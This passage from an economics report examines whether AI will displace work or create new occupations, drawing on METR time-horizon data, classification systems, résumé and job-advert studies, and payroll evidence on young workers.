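How soon this matters depends on how long people can stay better than AI at new tasks. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known measure of AI's progress, the time horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

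METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Progress was slower from 2019 to 2025, with an estimated doubling time of around seven months (METR, 2026).

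If the current rate continued, in a little under two years models would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours (27 × 2^6.2 ≈ 2,000). Someone starting a two-year course now would finish at about that time. New job titles, by contrast, have historically taken decades to employ large numbers of people.

Time horizons are a poor guide to whole jobs, however. They measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, and few employers would leave a worker who failed that often unsupervised. Many of the human times are also estimates, since by its January 2026 update METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The tasks also favour AI because their results can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design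 new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI managed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, even a gap this large is a delay of only about a year and a half. More importantly, the gap is widening, because task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

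AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

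Forecasts of full automation have a poor record. In 1965, according to Chicago Booth Review, Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Today's forecasters disagree mostly about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says AI will more likely than not surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts the chance at about 20 per cent, because he finds it unclear whether AI can keep accelerating research on a fixed stock of computers. Even so, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, within the careers of most people now at work.

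### While computing power is scarce

The best-known economic reply is that people would still have work even if AI were better than them at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it is most efficient to assign a task to whoever gives up the least by doing it.

Suppose an hour of computing time can produce $100 worth of drug research or answer ten customer calls. A person can answer two calls an hour but can't do the research. Each call the AI answers costs $10 in lost research, so a firm gains by paying a person less than $20 an hour to answer calls, even though the AI is five times as fast.

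If computing power becomes so plentiful that the last hour of research is worth only $5, each call costs 50 cents in lost research, and the person's time is worth at most $1 an hour. Comparative advantage still guarantees the person something to do, but, as with Clark's horses, the pay may not be enough to live on.

Restrepo's model contains this argument, since wages in it settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, treat the model as a formal version of the idea that an AGI might still trade with people, much as people might trade with ants, because its time always has some other use. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that the model's striking predictions concern a world where computing resources are abundant. Until then, the argument holds, and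 shortages of chips and electricity protect wages. It would fail sooner if AI and people competed for the same resources, for instance if data centres pushed up the price of the energy and land that people also need.

### Services that people want from people

Comparative advantage protects work that machines could do when their capacity is better used elsewhere. Other work may be safe because customers would refuse to have a machine do it. Imas predicts that a "relational sector" will boom as people get richer, because the rich spend more on things with a human element (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Examples include doctors who make house calls, tutors who know the children and trainers who work around an injury. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* cites a similar forecast by the economist Tyler Cowen and Anthropic's Avital Balwit, who expect more coaches and mentors.

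This reply holds however capable AI becomes, because the customer is paying for a person. It also sets a minimum for labour's share of income. If people spent a fifth of national income on such services and the workers received all of it, labour's share could never fall below 20 per cent. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. If AI then tripled output and took over all other work, workers would still receive 60, which is 20 per cent of 300, but all of them would have to work in personal services.

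The 20 per cent is only an assumption, and much depends on it. People who say they prefer human service also use self-checkouts when the queue is shorter, so a survey of preferences would probably overstate the figure. Pay might also be low. Autor and colleagues argue that expertise earns a premium only while few people have it, and millions of former office workers could offer companionship or coaching. A few famous tutors might grow rich while most others competed for the remaining customers. If most households had lost their wages, those customers would mainly be the owners of the machines, so the size of the sector would depend on how many people shared in the profits.

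### The slowest tasks

AI may also be held back by the tasks it does badly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links, meaning that a lot of one input cannot make up for too little of another, just as extra flour cannot replace missing eggs.

Suppose a product takes $60 of machine work and $40 of human work, in fixed proportions. If the machine work becomes ten times cheaper, the product costs $46, and workers' share of the cost rises from 40 to 87 per cent. The product can never cost less than $40, however cheap the machine work becomes. In the simple task model behind the creation view, buyers spend a constant amount on each task, so automation always cuts labour's share unless new tasks appear. If tasks are instead weak links, needed in fixed proportions as in this example, workers can gain from automation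 even without new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti used data on past American growth to project how automation might affect future growth. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but gradually. Output is only about 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19 per cent higher in 2060. That pace would give workers decades to adjust.

The projection depends on AI taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace, which METR's figures give reason to doubt. The protection could also end abruptly. In the example, workers receive 87 per cent of the cost until a machine can do the last task, and then they receive nothing. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually become able to do every bottleneck task.

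Weak links also help only those who can do the slow tasks. If AI lacks research judgement, experienced researchers can expect higher pay, but a displaced invoice clerk cannot join them without years of training. People who don't qualify for any slow task would compete for the supplementary work.

### Cheaper products and bigger markets

The last economic reply is that demand may grow enough to keep everybody busy. The accounts office had to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*) to keep all its clerks. The elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to price, indicates whether such growth is likely.

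Suppose productivity doubles and the price halves. Sales rise by a factor of 2^*e*, but each unit takes half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* / 2, or 2^(*e* − 1). If productivity rises tenfold and the price falls to a tenth, the factor is 10^(*e* − 1).

| Elasticity, *e* | Sales when price halves | Employment, productivity doubled | Employment, productivity up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
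| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The same technology can therefore raise employment by 41 per cent in one industry and cut it by 29 per cent in another. More powerful AI makes both the gains and the losses larger, which is one reason economists who agree about the technology can disagree sharply about jobs.

Bessen's work on American cotton weaving shows that the elasticity of demand can change. During the nineteenth century, machines removed about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, because most people owned few clothes and bought far more as prices fell. In the twentieth century people already had plenty of clothes, so further labour savings cut jobs. An industry with growing employment today may be at an early stage of the same pattern. There may be a lot of unmet demand for legal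 advice and custom software, for example, but probably not for invoices.

The calculation also assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If productivity doubles but the price falls by only a quarter, sales at an elasticity of 1.5 rise by 54 per cent, and employment falls by 23 per cent (1.54 / 2 = 0.77). An industry with few competitors, where firms can keep more of the saving, could therefore lose jobs even if demand responds strongly to price.

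Jobs may appear elsewhere instead. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note that lower prices can also lead people to buy more in other sectors. Someone who saves on accountancy may eat out more often. This worked well when machines transformed one industry at a time, as when textile workers' children went to work in offices, but it works less well if AI is automating many industries at once. The formula also fails if AI does all the work on each unit, because extra demand then creates no extra work for people.

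### Keeping the agents on track

The economist Noah Smith argued in the newsletter Noahpinion in September 2026 that people are already finding new tasks about as fast as AI takes over old ones. Software engineers write less code but spend more time deciding what to build, checking what AI has written and fitting it into products.

Smith's direct evidence is a US Census Bureau survey. Among firms that use AI, 44 per cent said it supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10 per cent that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent that it introduced a task nobody had been doing. Displacement and new work look evenly matched, as they were between 1947 and 1987. But these are percentages of firms, not of tasks or workers, so a firm that replaced the work of 500 people counts the same as one that added one minor task. The survey also doesn't show whether people or AI do the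 new tasks. If AI does them, the survey supports the displacement view rather than Smith's.

Smith bets that, in the long run, people will always have jobs supervising AI agents, which act with little instruction. AI would have to act more independently to replace workers wholesale, and Smith thinks that would make it less reliable from a human point of view, so employers would need people to keep the agents on course.

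AI agents seem likely to need human supervision for some time, since an agent that acts alone for a week can do more damage than one that drafts an email. But that does not determine how many supervisors a firm would need. In the accounts office, five checkers replaced 40 clerks. More independent agents might need closer supervision and therefore more checkers, while more reliable agents would need fewer. Firms would also have good reason to let AI do the routine checking and keep a few people for the cases it flags.

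## Whether the new AI job titles are new occupations

If firms need people to supervise AI agents, those people will probably get a title such as "agent supervisor". Employers can invent titles freely, and in recent years they have advertised for prompt engineers, AI safety researchers and agent systems engineers. But a title becomes an occupation only if statisticians, employers and workers recognise a category of similar jobs behind it. Official classifications, job adverts and résumés give some idea of how far each group recognises such categories.

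### How an occupation becomes official

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the official US list of occupations. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes it, and federal agencies must use it for all their occupational statistics. A committee of agencies, chaired by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), recommends changes. The current version, from 2018, has 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit code. The first version, from 1977, had 662.

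The committee sorts occupations mainly by the work people do, and sometimes by the skills or training required. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says anyone proposing a new occupation should describe its duties and explain how they differ from those of listed occupations. The committee also asks which tools people use, but a new tool alone would probably not be enough, since architects were still architects after they moved from drawing boards to computers.

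Either BLS or the Census Bureau must also be able to collect and publish data on a new occupation. The committee sets no minimum size. A small occupation concentrated in one industry or region can qualify, while a larger one spread across the economy may not. This could keep AI work off the list for a long time. If 100,000 people supervised AI agents but most offices had only one or two such workers, a survey might find too few to report. Household surveys also collect only a brief description of each person's work, and the coders usually can't go back for more detail, so they might not be able to tell an AI engineer from a software developer.

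Since 2018 the committee has also had a formal principle of keeping categories comparable over time, which makes it reluctant to split them. People whose work fits no detailed occupation go into a residual category, such as "Computer Occupations, All Other". A new kind of computing job could therefore grow for years and appear in the statistics only as an unexplained rise in that category.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* argues for faster change because governments cannot track demand or plan training for jobs such as large language model engineer and blockchain developer without codes for them. This is a fair complaint about planning, but it assumes that these jobs are distinct occupations, which the committee would have to establish.

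### A list from 2018

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018, and intends to consider revisions every ten years from 2028. The 2018 revision took more than five years and added a net 27 detailed occupations. For the next one, OMB published a first request for comments in June 2024, suggesting care workers as a possible addition and inviting other proposals. The SOC committee was to publish its recommendations in a second notice.

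BLS's *2028 SOC Revision* gives 2027 as the date of the final list, but as of January 2026 it gave no date for the second notice. In the previous revision, OMB (2016) published the recommendations in July 2016 and the final version 16 months later, in its *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017). The same gap after a notice in early 2027 would put the final list in mid-2028, months after agencies are due to start using it.

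Even if there are no delays, the first statistics with any new AI codes would describe 2028. The old codes remain in force until then. For example, they will apply to the wage data used for foreign workers until the end of June 2027, according to the Office of Foreign Labor Certification's *Technical Release Notes for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Update* (2026). OMB settled the list of codes five years before ChatGPT became popular, so the lack of a code for prompt engineers is weak evidence that they are not an occupation.

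O*NET, the Labor Department's database, starts from the SOC and adds each occupation's tasks, skills and tools. Its set of occupations last changed in 2019. Most estimates of AI exposure use its task lists, so a missing task can distort them. A Stanford working paper used interviews with workers to find 79 missing tasks across only six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). In June 2026, the department asked the public how to modernise O*NET, according to AILA's *DOL Request for Information on Online Career Tools* (2026), a notice for immigration lawyers.

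China updates its list of occupations more quickly. People's Daily Online's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) reports that in September the government recognised 11 new occupations, including technicians for AI-equipped robots, and 23 new specialties within existing occupations. Official recognition does not measure how many people do each kind of work, but it does distinguish new occupations from new branches of old ones.

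### One change, several counts

American statistics have no separate category for specialties, so the same change can look like new work in one source and specialisation in another. A person with the title "Artificial Intelligence Specialist", which has been in the Census Bureau's index since 2000, counts as doing new work. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) has no code for AI specialists, so statistics based on it place the same person in an existing computing occupation or a residual category.

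Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 software developers into a new team and calls them agent engineers. The table shows what each count would record.

| What is counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in new job titles | 0 | 10 |
| Software developers, if the coders think the duties are still a developer's | 100 | 100 |
| Software developers, if the coders think the duties fit no listed occupation | 100 | 90, plus 10 in "Computer Occupations, All Other" |
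| People employed | 100 | 100 |

The firm has not hired anybody in either row, but someone could cite the first as evidence that AI creates occupations and the second as evidence for the specialisation view.

Official statistics also don't show when jobs get broader. When one job covers work from two occupations, the coders who classify it choose the occupation that requires more skill, and they consider the time spent on each only if the skills are about equal. An accountant who builds software tools with AI one day a week could be counted as an accountant or a software developer, depending on which work the coder considers more skilled, but not as both.

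### Whether AI workers resemble one another

Résumés can include work missing from the official lists, because people describe what they do whether or not it has a code. In *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, Nordfors (2026) used 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026 to study whether AI work had become an occupation. Nordfors works for BOLD, whose résumé-building websites supplied the data.

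Nordfors treats an occupation as a group of people and a vocabulary that sustain each other. Web developers, for example, share terms such as "React", "CSS" and "JavaScript" because they do similar work, and the other skills they list are also similar. If the terms appear together but the people are otherwise dissimilar, the technology may have spread among people with different careers. Nordfors therefore required both a shared vocabulary and a cohesive group of people to identify an occupation.

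To study the vocabulary, Nordfors tested every pair of 364 terms, mostly from computing. A computer reassigned each term to random résumés 200 times, keeping it as common as before. Two terms counted as linked if they appeared together in the real résumés more often than the shuffling would predict. In the second half of 2025, 199 of the 231 possible pairs among 22 AI terms were linked, or 86 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of pairs among all the terms.

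This vocabulary appeared suddenly. In late 2022, AI terms were no more connected than other computing terms. Between December 2023 and January 2024, the number of linked pairs jumped from 39 to 89, and the AI terms have stayed closely connected since.

Nordfors then applied the same test to people, counting two résumés as linked if they shared more terms than chance would predict. Software had sorted the résumés into seven groups. A score of 1 means that members of a group are as similar to one another as computing workers in general. The table gives the scores for the second half of 2025, with uncertainty ranges for the people scores. One group, Google's cloud, had too few terms for a proper test of vocabulary.

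| Group | Vocabulary | People | 95% range for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 2.21 | 1.12 | 1.03–1.21 |
| Amazon cloud engineering | 2.29 | 1.15 | 0.99–1.31 |
| DevOps (running and updating software) | 2.29 | 1.06 | 0.94–1.18 |
| Business intelligence | 2.00 | 0.97 | 0.90–1.03 |
| AI | 2.09 | 0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Microsoft cloud engineering | 2.25 | 0.89 | 0.77–1.02 |

Web development, a recognised occupation, was the positive control and passed both tests. The AI vocabulary was nearly as cohesive, but the people who used it were slightly less alike than computing workers in general.

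Nordfors also found that most AI workers had little in common beyond the AI label. The test compared everyone who mentioned any of the AI terms with an equal number of other people whose résumés were about as long. In late 2025, the AI group was 3.12 times as connected as the combined sample, but the score fell to 0.98 when Nordfors deleted the AI terms from the data. Deleting only seven general terms, such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", had the same effect, while deleting fifteen technical ones, such as "LangChain" (a tool for building AI applications), made no difference.

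The people who mentioned AI used to have more in common, as the scores without AI terms show.

| Period | Everyone who mentions AI | People who mention technical AI terms | Number in the technical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 2.08 | 1.76 | 229 |
| First half of 2023 | 1.04 | 2.31 | 280 |
| First half of 2024 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 691 |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1,686 |

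Before ChatGPT, people who mentioned AI tended to share a background in machine learning and data science. Business analysts, project managers and marketers then began to mention it too. The technical specialists remained a distinct group for longer, but data engineers and others joined them, and by 2025 the group had lost most of what had set it apart. The term "ChatGPT" came to be used more with management vocabulary, and in the finer groupings it appears with words such as "engagement" and "KPIs" rather than with engineering tools.

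Nordfors concludes that AI skills have spread into existing careers instead of forming a new one, so a data engineer who learns to build AI applications is still a data engineer. As further evidence, Nordfors cites the labour-market data firm Lightcast, which found that 51 per cent of adverts asking for AI skills were outside information technology, and Georgetown University researchers, who found AI work spread across 54 SOC codes in 2021.

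### How far to trust the résumés

The study is less precise than its 8.2 million résumés suggest. Nordfors kept only those that mentioned at least one of 34 AI or computing terms, then sampled 15,000 for each half-year. With samples of that size, five of the seven groups gave inconclusive results for people, including DevOps and both of the larger cloud companies. Only about 1.6 per cent of all pairs of résumés were linked, so a score of 1.12 for web developers means that roughly 1.8 per cent of their pairs were linked, and 0.94 for AI workers means 1.5 per cent.

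The result for AI is barely statistically significant, because the top of its 95 per cent range is 0.998, just below 1. Even if none of the seven groups differed from computing workers in general, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that at least one range would exclude 1 (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.3). Business intelligence, an established field, scored 0.97, which is not statistically distinguishable from AI's 0.94. The repeated fall in the scores without AI terms is better evidence, and Nordfors also trusts it more than the individual scores.

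The test may also be too strict. Nordfors gave data engineering as an example of a title that is not an occupation, because its terms never separated from those of business analysis. O*NET supports this reading, since it spreads data engineers across three occupations. But employers advertise for data engineers in large numbers and apparently know what they want, so work that fails the test can still offer people a career.

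A more basic problem is that the first people in a new occupation come from other jobs, and their résumés list those jobs. If a nurse, a lawyer and a programmer all became full-time AI evaluators last year, their résumés would look very different even if they now did identical work. The test may therefore detect an occupation only after it has its own training courses and a generation of people who have done nothing else, which web development has had decades to build up.

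The result also depends on which people and terms the study covers. Academic researchers and start-up founders, who are more likely than most to work on AI full-time, may not use BOLD's websites. The vocabulary consists mainly of general computing tools, so it would miss a new occupation in AI for radiology, for example. When Nordfors removed the word "AI" and used a finer grouping, the people in the resulting AI group scored 1.04, which is inconclusive. Nordfors therefore calls AI a "potential emerging occupation", even though the evidence so far favours diffusion.

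Nordfors also suggests that an official category for AI engineers might help create the occupation. The vocabulary already exists, and a recognised title could give people an identity, a career path and courses to take. If so, the SOC committee's decision on a new code would influence the occupation as well as record it, and a delay until 2028 could slow the development the committee is waiting to see.

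### Small clusters of adverts

Employers' adverts give more support to the creation view. In *Noise Is Signal*, Rawat (2026) analysed 84,988 job adverts from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. Software grouped the adverts by the similarity of their descriptions, ignoring the titles. A cluster required at least 30 similar adverts in a quarter, which left about one advert in seven outside any cluster. Researchers normally discard these adverts, but Rawat suspected that some described new occupations still too small to form clusters.

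The leftover adverts included 412 small groups of five or more similar ones, and 87 of these groups later grew into full clusters. Rawat scored each group on six features, including how alike its adverts were, how fast it was growing and whether different job sites described the work the same way. The four highest-scoring groups in the final quarter were all linked to AI.

| Group | Adverts, third quarter of 2024 |
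|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | 118 |
| Foundation model engineer | 94 |
| AI safety or alignment researcher | 87 |
| Agent systems engineer | 63 |

A foundation model engineer builds or runs the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and an agent systems engineer builds software that lets AI agents carry out tasks. None of the four job titles has an official code. When Rawat searched O*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026, the results included aerospace engineers and entertainers. The results for "AI safety researcher" listed computer scientists first, but also included animal breeders and proofreaders.

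These searches show that the official list lacks the jobs, but not that the jobs are occupations. Rawat's score is also higher for groups that do not match an O*NET occupation, so missing codes helped put these groups at the top. Rawat acknowledges that almost any job in the residual computing category gets the maximum score on this feature, including some that partly match existing codes.

Reviewers agreed that 77 per cent of the high-scoring groups were coherent emerging occupations. One group that failed was "AI Solutions Architect", because nearly all its adverts came from one large cloud company with its own system of titles. Two others used new technical terms for work that machine learning engineers were already doing. Adverts for a fourth, AI content moderators, rose quickly and then collapsed within a couple of quarters.

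Rawat reports that the four AI groups became stable clusters by early 2025, but the data the study describes end in September 2024. Rawat also added job sites in the final quarter, which helped raise the number of adverts from 10,934 to 15,368. Some of the growth in small groups may therefore come from wider coverage. The four groups together made up 362 adverts, or 2.4 per cent of that quarter's total, and the collection leans towards technology jobs.

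The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Rawat looks at what employers ask for and Nordfors looks at the people who might do the work. Both find that AI work has a distinctive vocabulary. Employers can agree on the duties of an AI safety researcher well before many people have similar careers in the field. Rawat's evidence is therefore consistent with a few small, early-stage occupations, while Nordfors's evidence fits a much larger number of people who have added AI to the occupation they already had.

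### Prompt engineers

Prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for language models, became the best-known example of a job created by generative AI. Some employers offered them high salaries. In July 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute advertised for a senior prompt engineer at £65,000 to £135,000 a year.

In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) counted such posts. On 7 April 2025 they collected LinkedIn adverts for five job titles from 60 countries, then removed duplicates.

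| Title | Adverts |
|---|---|
| Data engineer | 8,272 |
| Data analyst | 6,782 |
| Data scientist | 5,524 |
| Machine learning engineer | 1,958 |
| Prompt engineer | 72 |

Prompt engineers accounted for about 0.3 per cent of these adverts, and they would be a far smaller share of all vacancies because the search left out other kinds of job. The search required an exact title, so it missed adverts for the same work under another name, and a single day's adverts cannot show a trend. But the share is so small that neither problem is likely to change the conclusion much.

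The adverts described a distinct job, with more weight on language models, written communication and prompt design than adverts for the other four titles. On Rawat's approach, this would count in favour of a new occupation. But Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineering is a skill useful in many occupations, because so few employers wanted somebody to do it full-time.

Their data on skills support that conclusion. Adverts for prompt engineers mentioned prompt engineering as a skill 47 times, while those for the other four titles mentioned it 285 times. Even among jobs that specialise in data and AI, about six times as many mentions of the skill therefore came from existing occupations as from the new one. The skill was still uncommon in the existing occupations, with roughly one mention for every 80 adverts.

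Vu and Oppenlaender think that April 2025 was probably close to the peak, because people still wrote most prompts by hand then, and AI agents, which can write and improve their own prompts, came into wide use only late that year. They have no later data to confirm a decline, but their reasoning is plausible. It gives a concrete example of the problem the displacement view raises, in which people did the new task first but AI began to learn it before many of them could make a career of it.

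The title "AI engineer" has lasted better, partly because it is broader. LinkedIn ranked it as the fastest-growing title in the United States in 2025. But other researchers who studied 367 Dutch adverts for AI engineers from 2018 to 2021 found that employers used the title for three different jobs, one focused on building models, one on developing software and one combining the two. Vu and Oppenlaender left AI engineers out of their comparison because the title did not describe a single set of skills.

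### The headline counts

Lists of new occupations don't show how many people work in them. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, identify seventeen emerging categories, mostly in supervising AI, governing its use and running it in particular industries. They also describe a firm in which one person reviews the work of fifty bookkeeping agents. If that ratio were typical, reviewing bookkeeping agents could be a real occupation but employ only a small fraction of today's bookkeepers.

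The most quoted figure for jobs AI has already created is 1.3 million, which the World Economic Forum publicised in 2026 from LinkedIn data. LinkedIn can count job titles on a very large scale because its members enter their own. But this total does not separate people who moved into work that had not existed before from those who changed employer to do much the same work or only changed their title. A software developer whose company now calls them a forward-deployed engineer, because they work inside a customer's organisation, could add one to the count without adding to employment.

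The total also leaves out job losses. If 1.3 million people took AI jobs while employers cut a similar number of posts elsewhere, employment would not have grown. The figure is reasonable evidence that demand for people with AI titles has risen, but it doesn't show whether AI has created more jobs than it has removed.

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* projects much larger figures, with 170 million new jobs worldwide by 2030 and 92 million displaced, a net gain of 78 million. The projections combine a survey of more than 1,000 large employers with employment statistics. Employers may know their own plans for the next year or two, but they are less likely to foresee which jobs AI will be able to do in 2030.

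The Forum's projection of 170 million new jobs covers every major cause of change, including ageing populations, the move to clean energy and the rising cost of living, though supporters of the creation view sometimes quote it as if AI would create them all. The Forum attributes about 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the displaced ones to AI and information processing, a net gain of around 2 million.

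A "new job" in these figures also means an additional post, not a new kind of work. AI specialists are among the fastest-growing occupations by percentage, but from a small base. Farmworkers, delivery drivers and construction workers have the largest increases in number of people, while cashiers and clerks are among the largest losses. A cashier who loses a supermarket post and becomes a delivery driver would add one to both the jobs lost and the jobs created, though neither occupation is new.

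## What employment data since 2022 show

Lists of new job titles leave out the posts that firms cut or never fill. Payroll and tax records cover both, so economists have used them to compare employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They find no general fall in employment but disagree about whether AI has already made it harder for young people to start office careers.

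### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. They used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to rank occupations by exposure to AI, then divided the occupations into fifths.

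| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if their number had kept pace with that of others their age. This shortfall of 19 per cent (1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19) is up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable shortfall.

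Firms mostly shrank these groups by hiring less. A firm with 100 junior staff, of whom 25 leave each year, can cut the group by a tenth by hiring 15 replacements instead of 25. In the ADP records, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The people who lose out are therefore mostly applicants who were not hired, and layoff counts do not include them.

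The way people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic data on whether people hand tasks over to its Claude models or use them for help. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. Where people mostly used Claude for help, young workers' employment didn't fall in the same way, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. This fits the patent research, in which automation cut an occupation's employment and augmentation raised it.

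Base pay has hardly diverged. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, pay should rise where AI removes a job's easy tasks and fall where it removes the hard ones. These effects may cancel out, or employers may be slow to change pay. The pay records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Other things changed at about the same time as AI. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and many offices had moved to remote work, which can make juniors harder to train. The table shows the estimated gap between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed for workers aged 22 to 25, and how it changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are similar in other ways. It uses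 firms with records since 2018.

| Compared with occupations that have a similar... | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | −17.9 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| amount of remote work | −15.2 |
| share of graduates | −9.1 |
| all three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them include construction, which has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

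Remote work explains only a little of the gap in these data. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, including more exposed ones such as bank teller and receptionist. But the economists Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could and still found a link, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data.

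Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall but probably not all of it. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. If firms were only reversing the pandemic boom, the fall should have stopped after 13 points. Relative employment had fallen that far by November 2022, and the other 17 points came later. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about the same without computer occupations, and only slightly smaller without technology firms.

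Still, conditions in occupations exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT. Brookings describes research by Iscenko and Millet in which job adverts fell more in exposed occupations than in others. That decline began earlier in 2022 than ChatGPT's release in November, so ChatGPT can't have started it.

Education is the most serious rival explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and none of the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 per cent, so there are few similar occupations to compare across exposure levels. The pandemic may have damaged recent graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers. Alternatively, AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Among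 occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, so poorer schooling among graduates can't be the whole explanation.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did far better in the survey than at ADP's clients. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains some of the difference, but the national gap is only 4.7 points without weights. ADP's sample leans towards large firms, and some young people may have found work at small ones. The 19 per cent figure is therefore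 good evidence about office jobs at larger companies, but probably too high for the whole country.

### Firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn résumés to distinguish firms that use AI from those that don't, which a comparison between occupations can't do. The May 2026 version of their paper covers about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. These adopters were 3.7 per cent of the firms but employed about 16 per cent of the workers.

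Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. The trend in senior employment did not change. As in the ADP records, the cause was slower hiring, and juniors at the adopters became less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' adverts for junior staff, but not in those for senior staff. This is direct evidence that employers are changing the content of junior jobs as well as their number.

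The estimates control for anything that affects a whole firm, or all the juniors in an industry, in the same quarter. They could still be biased by something that specifically affects juniors at adopting firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested one such factor, rising interest rates, and found that juniors at adopters were no more sensitive to them than other workers. Their measure of adoption misses firms whose staff use chatbots without any formal project, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

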